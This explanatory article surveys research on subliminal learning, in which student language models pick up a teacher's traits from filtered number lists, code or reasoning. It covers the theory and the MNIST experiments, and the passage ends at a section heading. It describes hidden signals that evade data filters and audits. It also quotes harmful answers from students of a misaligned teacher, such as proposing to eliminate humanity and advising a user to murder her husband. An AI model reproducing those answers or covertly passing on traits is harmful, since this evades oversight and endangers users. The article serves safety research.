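# Subliminal learning: how one model's traits pass to another through unrelated data

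## Models, fine-tuning and distillation

Subliminal learning occurs when one language model acquires a trait of another by training on text with no evident connection to that trait. In the standard example, a model instructed to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists begins to name the owl as its favourite animal. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported the effect in July 2025, and *Nature* published their paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, in April 2026.

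A model can come to praise owls after training on lists that contain no owls, even though the experimenters had already removed anything that referred to the trait. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) say the central mystery is how data with no relevant meaning can pass on a meaningful trait. They also find it odd that the effect works mainly when the model that produced the data and the model trained on it have a common origin. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) warns that an ordinary audit of training data would miss the signal, at a time when text written by models is becoming central to training the most advanced systems.

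### From predicting text to an assistant

A language model is a very large mathematical function that works on text in pieces called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark, and it comes from a fixed vocabulary (50,304 tokens in the case of Pythia-160M, a small research model). Given the text so far, the model computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

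p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly across the tokens. To write text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text so far, and runs the model again.

A model's weights are the numbers that determine the function. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 175 billion of them. During training, a program takes the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, calculates which small change to each weight would have raised it, and applies those changes. All of a model's behaviour depends on the same weights, so a training step that improves its predictions of numbers also shifts its probabilities for everything else, usually by very little.

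In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the developer trains a network that starts with random weights to predict the next token across a huge body of books, articles, code and web forums. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that doing this well is demanding. Continuing a worked solution to 347 × 28 requires something like the algorithm for multiplication, and continuing a story about two rivals for a job requires some model of what each of them wants.

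A model that has only been pretrained mainly continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares two models' responses to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms in two sentences.

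Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model. Developers turn a pretrained model into a product through a long course of fine-tuning known as post-training. Lambert divides post-training into instruction fine-tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format; preference fine-tuning, which moves the model toward responses that people prefer; and reinforcement learning on problems where a program can check the result.

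The developer formats each conversation as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and the model writes the assistant's turns. Post-training gives those turns a recognisable character, meaning a stable set of dispositions. Marks and colleagues argue that the model learned to simulate many characters during pretraining and that post-training refines one of them, though they are unsure how complete this account is. Even if the account is wrong, "character" can still refer to the dispositions alone. A trait is a single disposition narrow enough to measure, such as how often a model names owls when asked for its favourite animal or how often it gives harmful advice.

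A system prompt, which is an instruction placed before the conversation, can also give a model a trait without any training. Blank and colleagues use prompts as short as "You love cats." Without the prompt, the model behaves as it did before, because its weights have not changed.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The name comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. They wanted to transfer what a large, slow network had learned to a small one, and they realized that the probabilities a network gives to wrong answers are informative. An image classifier may give a photograph of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is many times larger than the one for a carrot. The ratio reflects something the network has learned about cars, trucks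 and carrots.

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network, the teacher, made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one, the student, made 146 when trained in the ordinary way. When the student also had to match the teacher's probabilities, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, once they had corrected a single number that made it answer "3" too rarely. This looks like a precursor of subliminal learning, but it is much easier to explain. The teacher's output for an image of an 8 includes a probability for "3", so the student's training data contained explicit numerical information about 3s.

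For language models the technique has two forms. In soft-label distillation the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. In hard-label distillation it gets only the one token that the teacher happened to produce. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, write the quantity that training tries to reduce, at a point s in the text, as

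soft: D( π_T(·|s) ‖ π_θ(·|s) )

hard: −log π_θ(a\*|s), where a\* is a token drawn from π_T(·|s)

Here π_T and π_θ are the teacher's and student's next-token probabilities, and D measures how far apart they are, most often as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Developers use hard labels when a commercial service hides the teacher's probabilities or using them would cost too much. In practice, hard-label distillation is fine-tuning on text that the teacher wrote.

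A single hard label discards nearly all the information in the teacher's probabilities, but many labels together retain much more of it. Wang and colleagues note that with unlimited samples the hard-label objective is equivalent to the soft-label one (for the usual direction of the Kullback–Leibler divergence), apart from a constant that the student cannot affect. With finite data the two can still lead to different students, but a large collection of sampled text is a noisy record of the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher is slightly more likely to produce one number than another, the difference is invisible in any single list but can show up across the 10,000 lists that experiments on subliminal learning typically use.

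In on-policy distillation, a newer variant, the student generates the text and the teacher guides it along the way. Song and Zheng (2026) review the method at length in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, use a soft-label version, in which the student trains only on the teacher's probabilities and not on any text the teacher generated. They cite the growing use of on-policy distillation in post-training as a reason to study it.

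Commercial distillation usually trains a weaker model on the output of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. In experiments on subliminal learning, by contrast, the teacher is typically the same model as the student with a trait added. Fine-tuning on any list of numbers might change a model's answers about animals, so researchers also train a control student in the same way on the output of a model without the trait.

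Developers seldom train a student on everything a teacher produces, and filtering the data can improve the student. *CLI-Universe* (2026), a study of AI agents that work at the command line, started with 10,000 recorded attempts by a teacher, of which about 6,000 passed every test. A student trained on only the successful attempts scored 33.4 on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 28.2 for one trained on all 10,000. Filters for unwanted content similarly discard the samples in which a problem is visible and keep the rest, which assumes that the problem will be visible. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) discard any completion that contains something other than three-digit numbers and separators. Even with this very strict filter, some of their students acquire the teacher's preference for a particular animal.

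### LoRA

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the model. That is expensive, and much of the work on subliminal learning uses a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to add to them. For a single matrix of weights W₀,

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

W₀ is a d × k matrix that stays fixed. Training changes only B, which is d × r, and A, which is r × k. The experimenter chooses the rank r, which is normally far smaller than d or k. The constant α sets the size of the correction, and dividing it by r reduces the need to retune training when the rank changes. B starts at zero, so the correction does too, and the student begins as an exact copy of the model it came from.

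A 12,288 by 12,288 matrix in GPT-3 has about 151 million weights. At rank 8, B and A together hold only 196,608 numbers, or 0.13% as many.

Rank restricts the kind of change as well as the amount. At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so the correction always shifts the matrix's output along the same line, and the input affects only the size and sign of the shift. Rank 8 allows eight such directions. A student trained this way has to fit the teacher's numbers with a few broad shifts, which could plausibly disturb other behaviour too. Researchers disagree about how much this contributes to subliminal learning, and Nief and colleagues make their position clear in their paper's title.

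### The residual stream and steering vectors

A model's weights stay fixed while it runs. The numbers it computes from a given text are its activations. Most current language models are transformers, in which the activations that matter most here form the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a channel through which all the layers communicate. For each token, the model starts with a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token. Each layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. At any depth, the stream is the original vector plus everything the earlier layers have added, and the model computes its next-token scores from the final sum.

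Since the layers work by addition, an experimenter can add something too. A steering vector is a direction in the residual stream that shifts the model's behaviour toward some trait when someone adds it while the model runs. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) gives a simple recipe. Run the model on two contrasting prompts and record the stream at the same layer each time, as h₊ and h₋. Then, on a new prompt, replace the stream h at that layer with

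h + c(h₊ − h₋)

where c sets the strength. Middle layers work best. Blank and colleagues average over many prompts, taking the mean difference between the activations under a system prompt such as "You love cats." and those under a neutral one.

Steering, like prompting, changes no weights. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) mentions truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the concepts researchers have found as directions inside models. Steering does not always work. Blank and colleagues made vectors for sixteen animals in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and for four of them (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) steering never made the model give that animal as its answer.

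Researchers can use steering vectors to make a teacher, and perhaps to describe how training changed a student. *Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that a steered model can produce subliminal data, as prompted and fine-tuned models had in earlier studies. Fine-tuning changes a student's weights, but the effect on its activations might be close to adding the same vector every time. A researcher can check this by comparing the student's residual stream before and after fine-tuning.

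### Two meanings of "shared initialization"

Papers on subliminal learning often describe the effect as depending on a "shared initialization" between teacher and student. To initialize a network is to set its weights before training begins, but a language model is trained more than once, so the term can refer to different starting points. Hu and colleagues write of initializing a model to its pretrained weights, which is the starting point for fine-tuning. Hinton and colleagues write of randomly initialized networks, meaning networks that have random weights before their first training.

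Blank and colleagues use the phrase in the first sense, for a teacher and student made from the same trained model. That model is the pair's base model. (Marks and colleagues keep "base model" for one that has had pretraining only. The base model in these experiments has often been through post-training as well.) The possible cases look like this:

| Teacher and student made from | Same random weights before pretraining | Same trained base weights |
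|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Yes | Yes |
| Two Pythia-160M models with the same random start, pretrained on the same data in a different order | Yes | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, from separate developers | No | No |

Two models with the same base weights also started from the same random weights. Models that started from the same random weights can still end up with different base weights, because pretraining changes the weights so much that a different order of data is enough to produce a different model. The base weights and the random weights are the same only in a small network with no pretraining stage.

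The risk to ordinary practice depends on which kind of shared initialization, if either, the effect requires. A student smaller than its teacher cannot share the teacher's base weights, because the matrices have different shapes. If the effect required the same base weights, routine distillation of large models into small ones would be safe from it. So, presumably, would distilling a competitor's model, as Anthropic alleges three Chinese laboratories did by drawing more than 16 million exchanges from its model Claude. The risk would remain for a developer that trains a model on text from another version of the same model. However, Tang and colleagues report transfer between models that share neither kind of initialization, and whether the effect requires either kind is now in dispute.

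## The first experiments with number sequences

The claim that teacher and student must share a base model comes from the first experiments on subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues ran most of these on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family of models. Later groups have mostly kept the original design and changed one part at a time.

### The procedure

The experimenters first give the teacher a trait. A system prompt is enough to give it a favourite animal. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) reran the experiment on the original code with a prompt that begins "You love owls" and ends "Imbue your answers with your love for the animal." Cloud and colleagues also used fine-tuning to give some teachers their traits.

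The teacher then continues lists of numbers. One request in the paper's illustration, quoted by Willison (2025) in *Subliminal Learning*, is "Extend this list: 693, 738, 556." The teacher repeats those three numbers and adds 347 and 982. The wording and starting numbers vary between requests, and Nief and colleagues' version of the task can produce about 640,000 different requests. In the rerun by van der Weijden and colleagues, the teacher could add up to ten numbers between 0 and 999, sampled at temperature 1.

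The teacher in the rerun wrote 30,000 completions. A filter program removed any that contained something other than numbers, separated the numbers wrongly, or exceeded the requested length. It then cut the remainder to 10,000 so that every student trained on the same amount of data.

The student starts as a copy of the same model, without the system prompt about owls. It learns to predict the teacher's completions for the same kind of request, which makes this hard-label distillation. In the rerun, the student trained on the 10,000 lists three times, using LoRA at rank 8. Cloud and colleagues used the same rank for models they could train themselves.

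Finally, the experimenters ask the student questions such as "In one word, what is your favorite animal?" The rerun used 50 versions of the question and drew 100 answers to each. The student's score is the share of those 5,000 answers that contain the name of the teacher's favorite animal. This measure is crude. For example, Nief and colleagues found that students of a wolf-loving teacher often answered "wolverine", which does not count as "wolf".

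### The result and its controls

After training on the owl-loving teacher's numbers, the student named owls more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A control student, whose teacher had no favourite, named them 12% of the time. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* instead gives 12% as the figure for the model before any training. In either case, the rate was about five times as high after training on the owl-loving teacher's numbers. The experiment also worked when the teacher's favourite was a tree.

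The control student separates the teacher's influence from the drift that any fine-tuning can cause. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a model that might come to favour dragons after training on any lists of numbers.

A second control tests whether numbers from any animal-loving teacher could make a student name, say, pandas more often. For the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B, Cloud and colleagues plotted how often students named an animal after training on numbers from teachers that loved other animals. Van der Weijden and colleagues describe those rates as near zero for all but one or two animals. So the student acquires its own teacher's preference rather than just a general preference for animals.

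The choice of traits is a weaker point. Van der Weijden and colleagues note that the founding paper gives no procedure for choosing which traits to test beyond its main animals and trees, and doesn't correct statistically for testing many of them. If researchers report mainly the animals that worked, the effect will look more dependable than it is. To prevent this, *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* proposes fixing a list of traits in advance, training one student for each, testing every student for every trait, and checking whether each student gains most on its own teacher's trait. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge another limitation, that favourite animals and trees are very simple traits.

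### Code, reasoning and misaligned teachers

Number lists are convenient because they contain no words to filter, but few developers would train a commercial model on them, so Cloud and colleagues also had teachers write computer code. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this version in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, taking their prompts from an existing set of programs for the teacher to complete. The animal preference again passed to the student, though not every trait that passes through numbers also passes through code. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* reports that, for the small model GPT-4.1 nano, a preference for sequoias passed through numbers but not through code.

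Code is harder to clean than numbers because it contains comments and names that could refer to an animal. When Blank and colleagues repeated the code experiment with a cat-loving teacher, they deleted every sample that contained "cat" and then used another language model to look for subtler references, but the trait still transferred. Egan and colleagues tried material less like the original, including lists of colours, minerals and personal names, and summaries of news stories. They found transfer in every task, though it was very uneven. Lists of names passed on a love of all nine animals they tried, while news summaries passed on a love of whales almost every time but never a love of giraffes.

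The experiments that drew the most attention used a misaligned teacher, here a model trained to give harmful answers. This teacher too wrote lists of numbers. Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* reports that the researchers also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, including 666 and 911. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025), a follow-up study, copied this precaution and banned 13, 69, 187 and 420 as well.

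Students of the misaligned teacher gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, one student proposed eliminating humanity to end suffering. A student also advised a user who had had enough of her husband to murder him in his sleep. Live Science quotes both answers, but they are selected examples and don't show how often students gave such answers.

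In the version closest to commercial practice, the misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning as it solved problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of school-level mathematics word problems. Brodsky, in *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other*, reports that the reasoning looked correct in content and format, and that the researchers also filtered it. Students trained on it still gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions, while control students trained on an aligned teacher's reasoning did not. The control rules out the possibility that training on worked mathematics alone caused the misalignment.

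Egan and colleagues later used the same mathematics problems to pass on a favourite animal. They saw little effect when they asked about animals in the usual way. The effect was larger when they also asked for step-by-step reasoning, which made the question more like the training data.

### Tests for ordinary meaning

These results would be much less surprising if the data contained faint but ordinary clues to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* gives the example of a cat-loving model that writes more nines because people say cats have nine lives. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Scientific American that the filters might have missed material related to the trait. Cloud and colleagues accept that this is possible but argue against it. They suggest that filtering may be insufficient "even in principle" (quoted in Futurism's *Devil in the Details*).

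As part of their case, the researchers looked for the trait in the data in two other ways. A language model acting as a judge failed to detect it. In-context learning, in which a model gets the examples in its prompt and its weights stay unchanged, did not reveal it either. Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that wrote the numbers cannot tell better than chance which numbers go with which trait.

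These failures are strong evidence against any clue that a model could notice by reading. They are weaker evidence against a slight statistical bias because, as *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* also points out, such methods could miss faint meaningful content. Van der Weijden and colleagues looked for a bias directly. Their panda-loving teacher favoured certain numbers, mostly ones with consecutive digits such as 123 and 678, but so did the teacher with no favourite animal. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the two teachers' lists apart, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They conclude that no particular number produces the preference for pandas. That may be too strong, since slight differences add up across 10,000 lists, and something in those lists must differ if the student learns the preference from them.

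Cloud and colleagues also shuffled the numbers in the teacher's responses. A shuffled list contains the same numbers, so if certain numbers stood for owls, the student should still learn to prefer owls. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that shuffling destroyed the signal, but gives no figure. If shuffling does have this effect, the order of the numbers matters, and the explanation is not that certain numbers stand for owls.

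A later experiment by Tang and colleagues complicates this. Working with the much smaller Pythia-160M, they replaced every number in the teacher's lists with a random draw, weighted by how often the teacher chose each number to begin its completions. The new lists had no meaningful order, yet they kept between 40% and 92% of the transfer across four traits and three variants of the model, after subtracting the effect of control data. In this small model, at least, the frequencies of individual numbers can carry much of the signal. This test is not equivalent to shuffling, since a shuffled list mixes numbers from every position and the artificial lists use the first-position frequencies throughout. A signal in the frequencies also doesn't have to be meaningful, because a teacher could write 347 slightly too often for reasons unrelated to anything people have written about owls.

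### Different base models

The strongest evidence that the numbers did not refer to owls in any ordinary sense came from changing the student. A student made from another developer's model did not pick up the preference, as it should have if any capable reader could learn it from the numbers. Brodsky reports that numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed a GPT-4.1 nano student but had no such effect on a student made from Qwen2.5, and Live Science adds that transfer in the opposite direction also failed. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the founding paper, restates the finding that the preference for owls passes between models with the same base but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

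GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were an exception. They are separate products, but each showed an increased preference for the relevant animal after training on numbers from the other. Cloud and colleagues explain this by citing an OpenAI developer, who said in an interview that these two models share an initialization and that the smaller GPT-4.1 mini and nano do not. The developer described GPT-4.1 as an older pretrained model with new training on top. If GPT-4o was built on that same pretrained model, the two had the same weights after pretraining but different weights by the time of the experiment. The exception would then support a looser version of the rule, in which teacher and student must come from the same pretrained model but can differ in post-training.

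In 2025, Cloud told Brodsky that subliminal learning "only occurs" when teacher and student come from the same base model, and that developers therefore need to worry about it in a limited number of settings. The paper supported this with an experiment on recognising handwritten digits and a theorem about models that start from the same weights. By the time the paper was published in *Nature*, the wording had softened, and Nature Asia's press release says the effect "mainly" occurs when the two are the same model. New experiments may be the reason. According to *Subliminal Learning*, an unofficial summary on DAIR.AI's teaching site, the *Nature* version added a case of transfer between digit classifiers with different initializations.

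### Weaker results in open-weight models

Cloud and colleagues got the 60% result by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's commercial service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service changes the weights. When van der Weijden and colleagues set out to repeat the work, they found that the service was no longer available for these models. Outside researchers now have to use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but the effect was less consistent in those models from the start. According to Nief and colleagues, Cloud and colleagues found transfer in Qwen2.5-7B for only four animals (cat, penguin, panda and phoenix). Nief and colleagues later got several more to transfer by changing the rank of the LoRA correction.

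Van der Weijden and colleagues tested ten animals in Qwen2.5-7B and confirmed the general result, with somewhat larger effects than the original for eagles, pandas and phoenixes. But students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control student did. Training also reduced the share of valid answers to the question about animals from about 99% to about half. The invalid responses included some in which the model stated its preference, but not in the expected one-word format.

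The effect in an open model can still be very large. When the teacher's trait was a preference for Donald Trump, the Qwen student named him in about 78% of its responses, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma3-4B than in Qwen. Ministral-8B, from the French company Mistral, showed almost no effect for any trait, whether the teacher wrote numbers or chess moves.

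All of these estimates are less certain than their error bars suggest. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained five students for each trait, but trained all five on the same 10,000 lists. Nief and colleagues found that the random seed used to generate the lists matters much more than the seed used in training, so a second set of lists from the same teacher could give a noticeably different result.

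## Why training on unrelated outputs moves a student toward its teacher

Cloud and colleagues backed their rule about shared base models with a theorem about two networks that start from the same weights. If the teacher takes a small training step, and the student then takes one small step to imitate the teacher's output on some input, the student's step cannot point away from the teacher. This result holds for any input and any kind of output, so the training data need not be related to what the teacher learned.

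Training on a teacher's outputs pulls the student toward the teacher overall, but single weights and traits can still move away from the teacher's. Scientific American illustrates the pull by comparing a network to pushpins with strings between them. It overstates the effect when it says that pulling one string toward its position in the teacher will "inevitably" bring the rest of the student closer too.

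### The first-order argument

A network's weights can be written as one long list, θ, and its output on some fixed input as f(θ). The teacher and student both start with weights θ₀. Training changes the teacher's weights to θ₀ + d, where d lists the small change to each weight.

The Jacobian, J, is a table of sensitivities. It has a row for each number in the output and a column for each weight, and each entry is the rate at which that output number changes with that weight. For small changes the output responds almost in proportion:

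f(θ₀ + d) ≈ f(θ₀) + Jd

So Jd is the change that the teacher's training made to this particular output. The student starts at θ₀ and trains to reduce half the squared difference between its output and the teacher's:

L(θ) = ½ |f(θ) − f(θ₀ + d)|²

At the start the difference is −Jd. The gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, is −JᵀJd. Gradient descent moves the weights against the gradient, by an amount that the learning rate η sets, so the student's step is

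s = η JᵀJd

The inner product of s and d shows whether this step points toward the teacher. (To calculate it, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. It is positive when the directions are less than 90 degrees apart.)

d · s = η dᵀJᵀJd = η |Jd|²

A squared length is never negative. It is zero only if Jd is zero, that is, if the teacher's training left this output unchanged to first order. With a batch of inputs, the student's step is the average of many such steps, so it cannot point away from the teacher either.

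Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, derive the theorem in much the same way. The result also holds for language models, which normally train on probabilities with a different loss. According to Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, the matrix JᵀJ then becomes JᵀHJ, where H = diag(p) − ppᵀ and p is the list of output probabilities. H can shrink or stretch a direction but never reverse it, so d · s is still at least zero. A student that trains on sampled tokens takes the same step on average, with some random error.

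The argument requires the teacher and student to have the same Jacobian, J. J maps the teacher's change in weights to a change in output, and its transpose maps the difference in output back to a change in the student's weights. A student that started from other weights would have a different Jacobian, K. The inner product would then contain dᵀKᵀJd, which can be positive or negative.

### An example with two weights

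Suppose a network has two weights, w₁ and w₂, both starting at 0, and let the trait be w₁ − 2w₂. The trait's gradient is (1, −2), so a gradient step of size 0.1 that raises the trait moves the teacher's weights to (0.1, −0.2). The teacher's trait is now 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5.

The student trains only on an unrelated output, w₁ + w₂, which is −0.1 for the teacher and 0 for the student. The gradient of the squared loss is (0.1, 0.1), and with a learning rate of 0.5 the student moves to (−0.05, −0.05). Its trait rises from 0 to −0.05 + 0.10 = 0.05.

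These numbers match the theorem. J is the single row (1, 1), so Jd = −0.1 and η|Jd|² = 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The dot product of the two steps is also 0.1 × (−0.05) + (−0.2) × (−0.05) = 0.005.

The student's first weight moved away from the teacher's value of 0.1, to −0.05. The student still acquired a tenth of the teacher's trait, because its second weight moved toward the teacher's and the trait depends twice as strongly on that weight. Further training on this output would add nothing, since the student already matches it exactly. A student that also matched the teacher's value of 0.3 for a second unrelated output, w₁ − w₂, would have the whole trait, because only the teacher's weights, (0.1, −0.2), produce both outputs.

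Suppose another student has the same starting weights and takes the same step, but its trait is w₁ + 2w₂. The step lowers that trait to −0.05 − 0.10 = −0.15. This student has moved just as far toward the teacher, but its behaviour depends on its weights differently, so the movement has the opposite effect on its trait.

Whether the student's trait moves toward the teacher's also depends on how the teacher got its trait. A teacher at (0.5, 0) also has a trait of 0.5, but a gradient step on the trait would not have taken it there. Its unrelated output is 0.5, and a student that imitates that output moves to (0.25, 0.25). The inner product is 0.125, so the student has moved toward the teacher, but its trait has fallen to −0.25. This is possible because the theorem is about the weights, not the trait. To first order, the trait is guaranteed to move toward the teacher's only if d points along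 the trait's gradient, as it does when the teacher has taken a single gradient step on the trait.

### Limits of the theorem

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, describe the theorem as a local statement. It covers only the student's first update near the shared start, but real training takes hundreds or thousands of steps. After the first update, the student has new weights and therefore a new Jacobian. If the teacher has moved a long way, Jd also no longer approximates the change in the teacher's output well.

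The theorem also gives the direction of the effect but not its size. A teacher may have changed greatly in ways that hardly affect the output the student imitates. Zhang and Chen show this with networks that classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They made a teacher by training such a network further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The student started as a copy of the network from before the swap and learned only to match the teacher's digit scores on images of digits. In a very narrow network, with four hidden units, the student confused trousers and sandals about 41% as often as the teacher did (with a standard error of 16 points). Wider networks passed on less, and two small convolutional networks, a type designed for images, passed on almost nothing. The simulated quantum networks that are the paper's main subject passed on about 95%. Teacher and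 student started out identical in every case, so that alone is a poor guide to how much will transfer.

Madl proposes a way to predict the amount before training the student. His measure, coverage, is the cosine of the angle between the student's first step and the teacher's displacement:

coverage = (s · d) / (|s| |d|)

Coverage is 0.32 in the two-weight example. In small digit classifiers, coverage had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with how much students learned. Learning depended on the share of the student's step that pointed toward the teacher, and the raw strength of the signal, |Jd|² for a d of standard length, predicted it poorly. Madl found that coverage did not reliably predict learning in pretrained language models.

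A teacher with a system prompt is a more basic problem. A prompt changes no weights, so d is zero and the theorem does not directly apply. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that work since the founding paper has often concentrated on prompted teachers, so much of the evidence from language models comes from a setting outside the theorem's direct scope. One might extend the theorem by finding a small weight change that has about the same effect as the prompt and using it as d. Experiments would have to show whether such a change exists for a given prompt. Blank and colleagues pursue a related idea, using a steering vector instead of a weight change.

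The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam, the most common alternative, rescales the step for each weight separately, which could in principle turn a step toward the teacher into a step away from it. The theorem gives no reason to expect that traits would pass only with rescaling, but Blank and colleagues say this is what happened in their own language models. They say the original digit experiment, by contrast, worked with various optimizers and even after a single plain gradient step.

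### The digit classifiers

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a network small enough to study closely. The task is to classify images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. The network usually has two hidden layers of 256 units and 13 outputs. Ten outputs are scores for the digits 0 to 9, and the other three, called auxiliary outputs, have no assigned meaning.

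The teacher learns to classify digits from a loss computed only on its ten digit scores. The loss leaves out its three auxiliary outputs, but they change too because the network computes them from the same hidden layers. The student starts from the random weights that the teacher had before training. It learns to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of random noise, and never trains on digit images, labels or digit scores. The experimenters then show it images of digits and check which of its ten digit scores is highest.

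Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this with 100 random seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their students classified 55.28% of the test digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Individual students ranged from 26% to 76%.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, ran a set of controls on a network with one hidden layer:

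| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same random start as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Same start, hidden layer trained and output weights frozen | 73.11% |
| Different random start | 9.52% |
| Same start, only the auxiliary output weights trained | 8.37% |
| No training on the teacher's outputs | 8.37% |

The last two figures have to be equal because the digit scores do not depend on the auxiliary output weights. In the second row, nearly all of the effect remains when only the hidden layer can change, so the student's ability to classify digits comes from changes in the layer that both sets of outputs share.

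Li and colleagues also found that noise worked better than real images of digits, which would be odd if the student were picking up hints about digits. They explain that images of digits resemble one another and so activate a narrow range of directions in the hidden layer. Matching the teacher on them therefore constrains the student less. Images with even less variety, such as a single constant shade, did worse still.

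Their theory addresses the gap between weights and traits. Suppose that the teacher takes one gradient step on one image of a digit, and the student takes one step on one noise image. The change in the student's digit scores for the first image is then approximately

Δz ≈ η η_T MMᵀ (−∇ℓ)

Here η and η_T are the two learning rates, and −∇ℓ is the change in scores that would reduce the teacher's classification loss fastest. M combines the output weights with the sensitivities of the hidden layer. A matrix of the form MMᵀ, like JᵀJ, cannot reverse a direction, so the student's scores either move in a direction that lowers the classification loss or don't move at all. This result applies to the student's behaviour as well as its weights, but it holds only if the teacher took just one training step, on the same image used to test the student.

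### Many steps

Kitkana and Arora tested whether the pull toward the teacher lasts beyond the first step. At each of roughly 300 steps, they calculated the gradients of two losses at the student's current weights. The first was the loss the student was trained to reduce, on the auxiliary outputs. The second was its loss at classifying digits, which played no part in the training. If the two gradients point in similar directions, a step that improves the match on noise also improves the classification of digits.

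The gradients had a positive inner product on 78% of the steps, but they were almost at right angles, with an average cosine of 0.0075. Two random directions in a space with as many dimensions as this network has weights, about 270,000, would typically have a cosine of around ±0.002. The alignment was strongest early on, when the students also improved fastest at digits.

To find out whether such a slight alignment could be the cause, the researchers removed it. Whenever the inner product was positive, they replaced the training gradient g with

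g − (g · t / |t|²) t

where t is the gradient for classifying digits. The subtraction takes out the part of g that lies along t and leaves the rest. The students then scored 10.14%, which is chance, although they matched the teacher's auxiliary outputs just as well as before.

This is good evidence that the aligned part of the gradient carries the trait, but the test was one-sided. The researchers removed that part only when it helped the student classify digits, so the remaining steps pushed the student away from the trait on balance, and the students' classification loss did rise markedly. Removing it whether it helped or hurt would have been a cleaner test. When Kitkana and Arora tried a milder intervention, a penalty that weakened the alignment early in training and then faded out, accuracy fell only to 48.97%.

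Li and colleagues split the change in the student's digit scores into three parts to explain why such a weak pull adds up. One part always has the helpful MMᵀ form, another comes from the drift of the Jacobian during training, and the third comes from the teacher's steps on other images. They argue that the last two act like noise with an average of zero, so they cancel over many steps while the helpful part accumulates. The algebra doesn't guarantee that they cancel, but measurements support it. The student's scores moved erratically at each step but on the whole in the helpful direction, while the scores of a student with a different random start showed almost no such tendency.

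The accumulation has a limit, as expected from a local theorem. Zhang and Chen varied the teacher's learning rate, which changed how far the teacher moved from the shared start. The students' accuracy first rose with this distance, because a teacher that had learned more gave a stronger signal, but it fell when the teacher moved very far. Zhang and Chen think this is because many different weight changes can then produce similar auxiliary outputs, so the student can match the outputs without recovering the change that matters for digits.

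### Which weights the networks must share

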